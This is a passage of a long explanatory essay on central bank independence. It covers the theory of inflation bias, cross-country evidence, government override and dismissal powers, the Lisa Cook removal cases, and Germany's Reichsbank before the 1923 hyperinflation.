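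In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1997), Lars Svensson proposed appointing a banker with ordinary preferences but giving him an inflation target below the rate society wants. In the example, a banker with *λ* at 0.5 and a target of zero produces average inflation of 2 per cent and still offsets a third of each shock. Svensson concluded that such a target works better than Rogoff's conservative banker. Herrendorf and Lockwood replied in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that the inflation bias may vary, because wage-setters learn something about a coming shock before they sign contracts. A fixed target cannot remove a varying bias, so a conservative banker may still help. Svensson's scheme is also awkward in practice, because the bank would miss its published target by 2 points in an average year and would have to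 explain this to the public.

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum argued that a central bank need not have an inflation bias, because it can decline to chase extra output and still respond to shocks. In the model, a banker who aims for normal output has no such bias. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he never felt the temptation to chase extra output while he was there. McCallum's second argument, about contracts meant to keep the banker honest, is harder to answer. The government has to enforce such a contract, but it has the same reason as before to want more inflation, so the contract moves the temptation from the central bank to the government.

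Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, also argued in an article for the Cato Institute that the literature following Kydland and Prescott assumed somebody would stick to the rule without saying why. His explanation is that central bankers want the esteem of their profession, which they earn by delivering the mandate, more than they want popularity. He adds that this works only if society still honours public service and the mandate is clear enough for outsiders to check.

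If Blinder and Tucker are right, independence lowers inflation mainly by giving monetary policy decisions to people who are not seeking votes. This explanation is closer to Maskin and Tirole's model, in which elected officials pander to voters, than to Rogoff's, in which the central banker is unusually averse to inflation. Rogoff's and Tucker's explanations support much the same law, but Rogoff's implies that governments should appoint someone with that aversion, while Tucker's implies that they should appoint someone with a professional reputation to lose.

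### From theory to law

New Zealand acted first, with the Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which made price stability the bank's main task. The finance minister and the governor agreed on a published inflation target, at first between 0 and 2 per cent, and the governor chose how to reach it. In Britain, the Labour government elected in May 1997 gave the Bank of England control of interest rates five days after the vote, and an act of 1998 put the change into law. A committee of nine sets the rate to meet a target set by the chancellor, Britain's finance minister.

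The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required countries to make their national central banks independent before they joined the euro. It also made price stability the primary objective of the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over setting interest rates in January 1999. The treaty gives no figure for price stability, so the ECB chose its own, originally inflation "below 2%".

Debelle and Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose a central bank's final aims, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means of reaching them. Britain's central bank has only instrument independence, as New Zealand's did. The ECB has instrument independence and some goal independence, because it defines price stability for itself. They also noted that Chile, France, Mexico and Venezuela had strengthened their central banks by 1994.

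According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drew extensively on the research that Kydland and Prescott had started, as did discussions about the ECB. Economists also had other evidence, above all Germany's Bundesbank, which was older than the theory and had kept inflation low for decades. Governments had their own reasons too, and reforms tended to come after bouts of high inflation, while countries were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, and after neighbouring countries had changed their laws.

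### Comparing countries

Most researchers testing whether independence lowers inflation have measured independence by reading central bank statutes. Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini (1991) asked fifteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the governor's term exceeds five years and whether the bank must lend to the government automatically. Germany scored 13 and the United States 12.

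Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have high and variable inflation. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 per cent a year between 1955 and 1988, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged 7.6 and 8.5 per cent. Surprisingly, independence made almost no difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates, or to how much growth and unemployment varied, and Grilli and his colleagues called such a result a free lunch.

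The scatterplot became a textbook illustration. According to the caption in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, more independent banks "tend to produce" lower inflation, but sixteen data points cannot support that causal claim.

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) highlights an often neglected pattern in these studies. Among rich countries, the part of the indices that seems to drive the result is whether the bank can refuse to finance government deficits. Measures of the governing board's isolation from politics, such as how its members are appointed and for how long, had a negligible effect. The strongest statistical evidence from central banks therefore concerns a ban on a particular transaction and is of little help in judging secure tenure. However, rich countries seldom dismissed governors whatever their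 laws allowed, so differences in legal tenure may have had little chance to show an effect.

The same research compiled inflation by decade.

| Average annual inflation (%) | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Switzerland | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| United States | 2.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Japan | 5.4 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
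| Italy | 3.4 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| New Zealand | 3.2 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Average of 18 rich countries | 3.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

In the 1970s Germany and Switzerland had far lower inflation than the rest. But in the 1960s, when central bank laws were much the same, inflation in Italy and New Zealand was barely higher than in Germany. Most of these currencies were then tied to the dollar at fixed rates, which left national central banks little room to inflate. Critics of the studies object that averaging inflation from the 1950s to the 1980s mixes the fixed-rate years with the years that followed.

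Inflation fell after the reforms, but it also fell almost everywhere else. In the United States, it nearly halved between the 1980s and the 1990s, although the Federal Reserve's legal protection did not change in either decade. Japan had lower inflation than Germany in the 1980s, although the Bank of Japan gained legal independence only in 1998. New Zealand's fall, from 12.5 to 2 per cent, is the sharpest in the table, but much of it came before the act. Inflation there fell from nearly 16 per cent in 1987 to about 6 per cent in 1989, while the government was already leaving the bank alone to bring prices under control.

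Inflation also has further to fall in a country where it starts very high. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan, in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2005), compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. The seven improved more, but they had started from a worse position. After allowing for that, Ball and Sheridan found that the targets made no clear difference.

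### Law and practice in poorer countries

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), extended the test to 72 countries over four decades. They scored sixteen features of each bank's charter. To try to measure independence in practice, they also sent a questionnaire to specialists in 23 countries and counted how often each country changed its central bank governor.

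The index of legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation much better. In Argentina, governors lasted about thirteen months on average. A long legal term means little if governors routinely leave when a new finance minister arrives. Even where the law forbids dismissal, governments may find it easy to remove a governor by persuading them to resign. Turkey's president replaced three governors in under two years between 2019 and 2021.

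Governor turnover is an imperfect measure of central bank independence. A governor who does whatever the government asks may keep his job for decades and so be counted as independent. A governor may also lose his job because inflation is high, in which case inflation causes the turnover.

The former communist countries offered another test, because they wrote new central bank laws almost from nothing in the 1990s. *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti, 2001) examined 26 of these countries and found that, on average, they gave their central banks considerably more legal independence than rich countries had in the 1980s. Legal independence had no relation to inflation in the early stages of reform. The two were linked only once a country had gone a long way towards a market economy and stayed there.

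Posen, by then on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, complained in *When Central Banks Buy Bonds* (2010) that early research had wrongly emphasised legal forms and long lists of attributes, as though independence were "a finely calibrated matter".

### Do low-inflation countries choose independent banks?

The most serious objection to the cross-country evidence is that a public that hates inflation may both insist on an independent central bank and get low inflation for other reasons. Debelle and Fischer raised this objection about the rich countries. Germany is the obvious example, because the hyperinflation of 1923 made Germans unusually hostile to rising prices.

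In the model, a country whose own *λ* is 0.1 has average inflation of 2.4 per cent with or without an independent central bank. A country whose *λ* is 0.5 also has 2.4 per cent if it hires Rogoff's banker. Somebody looking only at inflation cannot tell the two apart, and if the first country also has an independent bank, they will wrongly attribute its inflation rate to the bank.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, attributed the preference for low inflation to banks and other lenders, who lose when inflation erodes the value of what people owe them. In some countries, these lenders have the organisation and political access to oppose inflation. He argued that differences in this opposition explained both central bank independence and inflation between 1950 and 1989. A country that copied the law on independence without having the political support might therefore not get lower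 inflation for long. Venezuela, one of the countries on Debelle and Fischer's list, later rewrote its central bank law, made the bank lend to the state oil company and had hyperinflation by 2017.

Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). They compared inflation in 62 countries after 1973 and included other possible causes, such as openness to trade, government debt and past inflation. Central bank independence then explained little of the variation between countries, and much less than openness to trade and the government's need for revenue.

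One approach follows each country over time as its law changes. In *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate*, Masciandaro and Romelli (2022) did this for 65 countries between 1972 and 2014, using an index that Davide Romelli built. Countries often reform because inflation has been high, which biases a simple comparison, and their method tries to correct for this. They found that independence reduces inflation in both developing and rich countries, but called the results preliminary. The size of their estimate depends on how well the method separates the effect of a reform from that of the crisis that led to it.

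Even if public dislike of inflation leads countries to make their central banks independent, as the reverse-causation argument holds, independence may still lower inflation. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that shares the public's dislike of inflation still produces more of it than anyone wants, so the public may need an independent bank to get low inflation. Posen's argument is strongest against copying the law in countries where nobody powerful will defend it. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, agrees on this point. In a lecture at a Bank of Japan conference, Kohn (2026) said that the degree of independence in a democracy ultimately depends on political support, with legal protections as reinforcement.

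### Tests inside one country

Studies of a single country avoid the problem of national character. Britain's announcement in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates surprised investors. Mark Spiegel's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (1998) compared the yields of British government bonds that compensate their holders for inflation with the yields of bonds that do not. Spiegel used the gap as a rough measure of the inflation investors expected, much as Klerman and Mahoney used share prices to measure what investors thought of independent judges. After the announcement, the gap narrowed by roughly half a percentage point. Britain's voters, banks and history did not change overnight, so only the announcement can easily explain the drop. The drop was in expected inflation, though, and actual inflation had already been falling for several years.

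In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel studied what happens when politicians put pressure on a legally protected central bank. He used archives to count personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. A president may meet officials just to get advice in a crisis, so contact doesn't always mean pressure. To work out how a rise in pressure affects the data, he used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign to make the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, loosen policy before the 1972 election.

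Drechsel estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by about 8 per cent, with no clear gain in output. This closely matches the inflation bias that the theory describes. The estimate relies heavily on one president, and food and oil prices also rose sharply in the years after 1972, which a statistical model may not fully separate from Nixon's influence. Kohn draws a similar lesson from Nixon and from Lyndon Johnson's pressure on an earlier chair, William McChesney Martin. The "for cause" rule protected governors in both cases, but it did not stop the presidents from pressuring them.

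### What low inflation costs, and who pays

Rogoff's theory predicts that independence makes output less stable, but Alesina and Summers did not find this effect. Debelle and Fischer looked for it in recessions, measuring how much output a country lost, as a share of a year's GDP, for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation. A credible bank should be able to reduce inflation with little lost output, because people believe it will do so and quickly lower their wage demands.

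In the early 1980s the United States lost 16.2 per cent of a year's output in bringing inflation down by 8.8 percentage points, or about 1.8 per cent per point. Germany, with the most trusted central bank in Europe, lost 21.2 per cent for a 6-point reduction, or about 3.6 per cent per point. Across the rich countries, output losses in recessions since 1962 were larger on average where the central bank was more independent. Debelle and Fischer suggest that people who are used to stable prices adjust their own prices less when policy changes, so output falls more. Countries with independent central banks still had better economic performance on average, which Debelle and Fischer suspected was partly due to more disciplined governments and smaller shocks.

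Morris argues that when a central bank raises interest rates to stabilise prices, it sacrifices jobs and holds down wages, and so moves wealth from labour to capital. She applies Tucker's principle that unelected bodies should not make large distributional choices, and concludes that monetary policy violates it. She therefore wants elected governments to keep ultimate control, and proposes a job guarantee and compulsory saving so that fighting inflation would put fewer people out of work.

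The decision would still have distributional effects if ministers made it. Unexpected inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers, and the largest borrower is usually the government. Tucker describes the power to create money as always latently a power to tax, and therefore thinks elected ministers are the last people who should hold it. Morris's objection is weak against the theory of the inflation bias, because permanently higher inflation would not create more jobs for workers. It is stronger on the question of how fast to bring inflation down once it has risen, since the speed determines how many people lose their jobs and for how long.

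Debelle and Fischer, both mainstream economists, reached a similar view, writing that this trade-off is not best left to a bank isolated from political pressure. Their example was Germany after reunification. In 1991, with inflation rising, the Bundesbank could have raised short-term rates to 15 per cent but chose to move more slowly. In the autumn of 1993, with the country in recession, it could have cut rates quickly but chose not to, which delayed the recovery. German law required the bank to safeguard the currency but let it decide how much unemployment to accept in doing so.

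## How can a government dismiss or overrule an independent central banker?

Several governments that gave up control of interest rates kept a legal power to take it back, though the law usually requires ministers to use that power publicly. The US government has no such power. A president who wants different interest rates can try to persuade the officials who set them, replace them as their terms end, or look for grounds to dismiss them.

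### The Coyne affair

Canada gave its government the power to override the central bank after a dispute in which the government's only lawful way to change monetary policy was to remove the governor. James Coyne, who became governor of the Bank of Canada in 1955, kept credit tight while unemployment was rising. His speeches urging Canadians to rely less on foreign capital also embarrassed John Diefenbaker's Conservative government. The law was unclear about who was ultimately responsible for monetary policy, and finance ministers of both main parties had told Parliament that the government was not.

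In May 1961, seven months before the term of James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was due to end, the finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked him to resign. Coyne refused. He held office during good behaviour, as English judges do, so the government introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. Ministers complained about his policies and about a pension increase that the bank's directors had voted him. The House of Commons passed the bill without hearing Coyne. The Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, let him testify and then rejected the bill. Coyne resigned at once, treating the vote as a vindication.

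Louis Rasminsky, who succeeded James Coyne as governor of the Bank of Canada, took the job only after publicly settling how the bank and the government would divide responsibility. The bank would run monetary policy, but a government that seriously disagreed could direct it, and a governor who could not in good conscience carry out the direction should resign. Parliament put the government's power into law in 1967, though no minister has ever used it. The finance minister must first consult the governor, and then needs the cabinet's approval for a written directive with specific terms and a fixed duration.

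If Fleming had had this power in 1961, he could have ordered easier credit and let voters judge the result. Without it, the dispute over interest rates became a dispute over the governor's pension.

### Orders that ministers must publish

Britain, Australia and New Zealand have similar powers, which differ mainly in how bad things must be before ministers can act.

| Law | When ministers may act | How long the order lasts | Publicity | Times used |
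|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | Three months at most | Order goes before Parliament and lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it | None |
| Reserve Bank of Australia's act of 1959, section 11 | Treasurer and bank cannot agree | No fixed limit | Order and a statement from each side go before Parliament within 15 sitting days | None |
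| Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 | Government wants an aim other than price stability | 12 months, renewable | Order goes before Parliament and into the official gazette | None |
| Bank of Canada Act, as amended in 1967 | Minister and governor still disagree after consultation | Period stated in the directive | Directive appears in the official gazette at once and goes before Parliament within 15 days | None |

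The British test for overruling the central bank is the strictest. No chancellor used the power during the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic of 2020, although both plausibly met the requirement of extreme economic circumstances. The Bank of England was already cutting rates in both emergencies, so ministers had nothing to overrule.

Australia's override grew out of the Depression, when the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, refused to finance the Labor government's recovery plans. The present procedure dates from 1951. The treasurer and the bank must first try to agree. If they fail, the bank sets out its case in writing, and the cabinet may then decide the policy. The government must tell the bank that it accepts responsibility for the decision.

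In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended repealing the government's power to overrule the bank, saying it weakened the bank's independence. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, put the repeal into a bill. Two former treasurers from opposing parties, Peter Costello and Paul Keating, objected because they thought an elected government should have the final say. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes Chalmers needed in the Senate, said they would support the bill if he used the power to force a cut in interest rates. He refused. Two months later Parliament passed an act that moved interest-rate decisions to a new specialist board but kept the government's power to overrule them.

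The Greens' demand is a good argument for repealing the power, because as long as it exists somebody can ask the treasurer to use it for an ordinary rate cut. But Chalmers was able to refuse in public, and the bank did not change its rate, which is an argument for keeping the power.

New Zealand's 1989 central bank act was a reaction to Robert Muldoon, who was both prime minister and finance minister from 1975 to 1984 and controlled monetary policy himself. The act let a government depart from price stability only by a public order, after which the minister and the governor had to agree on new targets. The 2021 act that replaced it kept a temporary override, although a committee now sets interest rates instead of the governor alone.

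New Zealand's ministers have found it easier to change the central bank's mandate than to override the bank. The coalition formed after the 1996 election widened the inflation target from 0–2 per cent to 0–3 per cent. A Labour-led government added employment to the bank's task in 2018, and the next government removed it in 2023. These changes were public and lawful, and none required anyone to admit overruling the bank. A government that sets the target has little use for an override, which probably explains ministers' restraint better than any special respect for central bankers.

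The Bank of Japan Act of 1997 gives ministers a weaker power. Government representatives may attend the policy board's meetings and ask it to postpone a vote, but the board decides whether to agree. In August 2000 they asked it to delay ending its zero interest rate policy, but the board refused and raised the rate. The government's objection was published, and it was arguably right, since the board had to reverse course the next year as the economy weakened.

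### Dismissal, non-renewal and money

The same laws limit dismissal, usually more tightly than they limit orders. In Britain, the Bank of England can remove a governor only with the chancellor's consent, and only if it concludes that the governor is bankrupt, has been absent from meetings for three months or is unfit for the job. New Zealand's 1989 act was unusual because it let the government dismiss the governor for missing the inflation target. When inflation edged above the 2 per cent ceiling in the mid-1990s, the bank's directors reviewed the performance of the governor, Don Brash, and did not recommend removing him. Automatic dismissal would have been harsh, since food or oil prices, which no central bank controls, can push inflation above a narrow target.

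Governments more often wait for a term to end. Philip Lowe, the governor of Australia's central bank, suggested during the pandemic that interest rates would probably stay at their record low until 2024, then raised them twelve times from May 2022. The government let his seven-year term expire in 2023, although his two predecessors had each received an extension. This is lawful, and it does not necessarily mean that Lowe did anything wrong. But a governor who hopes for a second term has a reason to please ministers, the same problem Hamilton saw with judges who need reappointment. Members of the ECB's Executive Board cannot serve a second term, so they do not have this incentive.

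A government can also push out a governor through its control of the budget. Adrian Orr, New Zealand's governor, resigned in March 2025 after the bank's board was willing to accept considerably less government funding than he thought it needed. No minister had to dismiss him or overrule an interest rate decision.

### The European Central Bank and the Latvian governor

The European Union's treaties give governments no power to overrule the European Central Bank and forbid them to try to influence its decision-makers. The finance minister who chairs the EU's Council may attend meetings of the bank's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area, and may submit a motion but not vote.

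The Governing Council also includes the governor of each euro country's national central bank. National governments appoint these governors and might want to remove them, so the ECB's statute requires terms of at least five years. A country may dismiss its governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct. The governor or the ECB can challenge a dismissal at the EU Court of Justice.

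The Court first applied this rule to Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank. Latvian anti-corruption officers detained him in February 2018 on suspicion of taking a bribe. They released him two days later but barred him from acting as governor. He and the ECB challenged the ban in the Court of Justice. Latvia argued that the ban was a temporary measure in a criminal investigation and that he had not lost his office.

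In February 2019 the Court ruled against Latvia. It treated the suspension as a removal, because a government could otherwise get around the protection by imposing one temporary ban after another. Latvia did not have to prove his guilt, but it did have to supply enough evidence to suggest that he had committed serious misconduct, and it had not done so. The Court then annulled the ban, which was exceptional because it normally declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to put things right.

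American courts have declined to decide whether the suspension of Judge Pauline Newman, which her colleagues have repeatedly renewed, amounts to removal from office. The European Court of Justice did answer that question for Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, and its answer protects independence better. But it also let him return to work while he was being prosecuted for bribery, and he kept his seat on the European Central Bank's Governing Council until his term ended in December 2019. The criminal case continued throughout, since the court had protected his office without giving him immunity from prosecution. Four years after he left office, a Latvian court convicted him of bribery, which he denied, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

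### The first attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the main US mortgage-finance companies, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had described two homes at once as her main residence to borrow on better terms. Less than half an hour later President Trump demanded her resignation on social media. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal.

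The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Its voting members are the seven Federal Reserve governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four other regional bank presidents. In August 2025 Trump had two of his own appointees among the governors and a vacancy to fill, so replacing Cook would have given his appointees four of the seven seats, a majority. A majority of the governors can also remove the regional presidents, who hold the other five votes.

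Cook sued, and a federal judge ordered the Federal Reserve to keep her in office. The Federal Reserve Act does not define "cause", and the judge read the term as covering only a governor's conduct on the job. An appeals court left the order in place, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift it while the case continued.

In *Trump v. Cook* the government made three arguments. The first was that courts could not review the president's finding of cause. The second was that, if they could, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would count as cause, unless it was a disagreement over policy. The third was that even if the dismissal was unlawful, a court could not keep Cook in office during the lawsuit and could at most award her back pay later. On 29 June 2026 Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, answered that accepting any one of these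 arguments would turn for-cause protection into at-will employment. Under the third, the protection would hardly constrain a president, because nobody could enforce it until years later.

The majority also rejected Cook's definition, which limited "cause" to ineligibility, inefficiency, neglect of duty and misconduct in office. It set what Roberts called "a substantial threshold" and told courts to consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts must also ask whether the charge truly suggests unfitness or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement, a phrase from an 1879 New York case. Judges should defer to the president on that question but need not be naive.

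Cook won on the narrower ground that she had not been given proper notice and a hearing. The Court had held in 1901 and 1903 that an official with a fixed term and protection from dismissal at will must have both before removal, and Roberts concluded that Congress legislated with that rule in mind when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. A governor need only receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline, and the whole exchange can be in writing. A social media post calling on Cook to resign did not meet this requirement.

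Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the statute mentions neither notice nor a hearing, and stressed that the Supreme Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the Court had held up the case for nine months and then ruled on a file that did not even contain the mortgage applications. His complaint has some force, because the ruling settled much of the law but none of the facts. The Court did not decide whether Cook had made a false statement, whether a false statement made before she took office would be sufficient cause, or how much weight courts should give the president's view of it. It confirmed in a footnote that Trump could try again to remove her.

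### *Slaughter* and the missing principle

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired in 2025. He gave none of the reasons that the commission's statute required, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Bedoya resigned during the case, and Slaughter continued it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that courts had at first applied this precedent broadly to protect multi-member boards. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether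 the same applies to judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

Roberts wrote both majority opinions, and only Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined him in both, so the distinction between the two agencies depends on their two votes. The three liberal justices would have protected both agencies. The other four conservatives sided with the president in both cases, though only Thomas would have held that the Constitution forbids any protection for the Federal Reserve's governors.

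Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, objected that no clear principle supports the line. *Slaughter* held, without exceptions, that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, and that the president must control it. The Federal Reserve plainly does this when it writes rules for commercial banks and penalises those that break them. Barrett asked how history could support both an absolute rule and an exception to it, and whether all the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers were close enough to monetary policy to fall within the exception.

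Roberts relied on the early national banks, whose independence the founding generation accepted. Thomas replied that those banks were private companies that had no authority over other banks and did not officially set monetary policy. He is right about the difference in powers, so the history is a weak basis for protecting a modern regulator. Roberts's better argument is that the founders wanted to keep politicians away from the creation of money, and that this reason applies more strongly to a central bank that now controls it. But this argument supports independence in setting interest rates far more easily than in supervising banks. Roberts himself warns that Congress could not necessarily give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy.

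Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason. He wrote that if the Court had left the question open, a president might have tried to remove several governors at once, causing turmoil in the markets. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Cook* is for now the only exception to *Slaughter*.

### The second attempt

Trump then followed the Court's instructions closely. The administration gave Cook formal notice in August 2026, and on 7 October Trump signed a memorandum, *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (The White House, 2026), creating a panel to hear the case. The title echoes Roberts's opinion, which cited the "committee of inquiry" President William Howard Taft convened before he dismissed two customs officials, as an example of a more formal procedure than the law requires.

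The committee that will report to Trump on whether there is cause to remove Cook has three members: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. They first set the hearing for early November. CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud* reports that the rules allow Cook to submit a written statement, evidence and written witness statements. The hearing is private, but the White House will have a transcript. The committee may question Cook or let Justice Department staff do so.

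Formally, this is more than the Supreme Court required. Cook's lawyers replied that she welcomed a chance to clear her name but that Trump had repeatedly said he had already decided to fire her. They called the committee "demonstrably biased" but did not yet rule out an appearance, according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 6 November the two sides jointly asked the judge to pause the original lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported.

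By then the administration had warned Cook that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. On 17 November her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, declined for her in a public letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), he called the panel a façade for a decision already made and argued that she had a duty to the Federal Reserve not to take part in a proceeding that would undermine its independence. The refusal was conditional, and *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reported that he wanted a senior economic adviser taken off the panel and different rules for disclosing the evidence. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* also reported that she would stay away unless the administration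 made major changes. The hearing remained set for 14 December.

Lowell's objection to the panel is reasonable. Hassett works for the man who made the accusation and wants lower interest rates, and his committee can only advise that man. But the Supreme Court required a chance to respond before a final decision, not an independent tribunal, and a governor who declines that chance may find it harder to complain later about the procedure. The accused governor still has reasons for caution, because mortgage fraud is a federal crime and anything she told Justice Department staff could be used in a prosecution.

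If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will probably have to decide whether the allegation amounts to cause, a question they avoided in June. His public statements may then count against him, because Roberts told judges to look for signs that a president wants to install somebody more congenial, and few presidents have been so open about what they want from a central bank.

### Investigation and appointment

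Presidents can also put pressure on a governor without claiming the power to dismiss them. In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Federal Reserve with grand jury subpoenas in a criminal investigation of its building renovations and Jerome Powell's testimony to Congress about them. Powell, then the chair, said in a recorded statement that he was being threatened with charges because the Fed had set interest rates without following the president's preferences. In March a federal judge quashed the subpoenas.

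Rules on removal do not cover this kind of pressure. The Federal Reserve Act requires cause to remove a governor, but not to investigate one, and an official can lose money and reputation even if the investigation comes to nothing. Exempting governors from investigation would not be sensible, since they can commit crimes, as the Latvian case showed. A judge's scrutiny of the subpoenas and the senator's threat over the confirmation of Powell's successor protected Powell.

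Filling vacancies is slower than dismissing members, but it raises no legal difficulty. Adriana Kugler left the Federal Reserve Board in August 2025, before her term ended, and Trump gave her seat to Stephen Miran, who at first took unpaid leave from his White House job instead of resigning. At his first meeting, that September, Miran voted for a larger interest-rate cut than his colleagues wanted and lost 11 to 1.

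Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, became chair on 22 May 2026. The chair leads the committee's discussion and speaks for it but has only one of its twelve votes. Trump wanted lower rates, yet the committee raised them in September. On 28 October it held them at between 3.75 and 4 per cent by 10 votes to 2, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook*. The two dissenters, Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted higher rates. Hammack is president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, a post that the president of the United States does not fill.

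At his press conference that day, a reporter asked Warsh whether he or the Federal Reserve would have any part in the hearing against her. "Not to my knowledge," he said. The committee's next interest rate decision was due on 9 December, five days before the hearing.

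## When have independent central banks failed or outgrown their mandates?

The rules that kept Lisa Cook in office would also protect a central banker who was making a terrible mistake. In 1923 the president of Germany's central bank kept printing money through the worst inflation in the country's history and refused to resign. Other independent central banks have done too little in a crisis, given way to politicians who had no power to command them, or taken on work that no legislature clearly gave them. Whether a power to correct them would have helped depends on how the government of the day would have used it.

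### Germany's Reichsbank

The Reichsbank opened in 1876 under the authority of the chancellor, who could give its directors orders. Mee's *In Search of the Reichsbank* (2019) records only two times a chancellor did so before the First World War. The tighter restraint was a rule requiring the bank to hold gold or its equivalent worth a third of the notes it issued. When war broke out in 1914, the government let the bank count notes from newly created loan bureaus in place of gold. The bureaus accepted war bonds as security, so the more the state borrowed, the more the Reichsbank could print. By the end of the war the money supply had grown fivefold and wholesale prices had roughly doubled.

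The Weimar Republic, like the German Empire before it, spent far more than it raised in tax, and in 1921 the Allies set its war reparations at 132 billion gold marks. Rudolf Havenstein, the Reichsbank's president since 1908, warned ministers in confidential letters. The bank once threatened to cut off the government's credit, but it kept lending.

The Allies demanded independence for the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, in return for postponing reparations payments, and the German parliament passed the Autonomy Law in May 1922. The bank's directors no longer had to obey the chancellor. They held office for life, and neither the old law nor the new one provided any way to dismiss them. In June the Allied Reparation Commission complained that the law set no limit on how much the bank could lend to the government. The independent Reichsbank was therefore free to keep financing the state,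 and it did so. Hyperinflation, which by convention means prices rising more than 50 per cent a month, also began in June.

Havenstein thought of himself as a loyal civil servant. In March 1922, when the law was expected but not yet passed, he wrote to the governor of the Bank of England that he saw "limited possibilities" for a change of course. He believed that reparations had pushed down the mark and that the weak mark had raised prices, so the bank had to supply enough notes for people to trade at those prices. If it stopped, he expected the economy to collapse, and memories of the 1918 revolution were still fresh. The historian Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich observed that the bank now depended on its own leaders' judgment of the national interest. Its mandate did not require them to keep prices stable.

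In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because reparations were late. The German government created new money to pay workers and firms there to resist by not working. A dollar cost about 9,000 marks on New Year's Day and 4 million in August, according to Financial History (2022). *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982), by the economist Thomas Sargent, reproduces the following price index for the second half of the year.

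| Month, 1923 | Wholesale prices as a multiple of 1913 | Increase over the month before |
|---|---|---|
| July | 75,000 | 3.9 times |
| August | 944,000 | 13 times |
| September | 24 million | 25 times |
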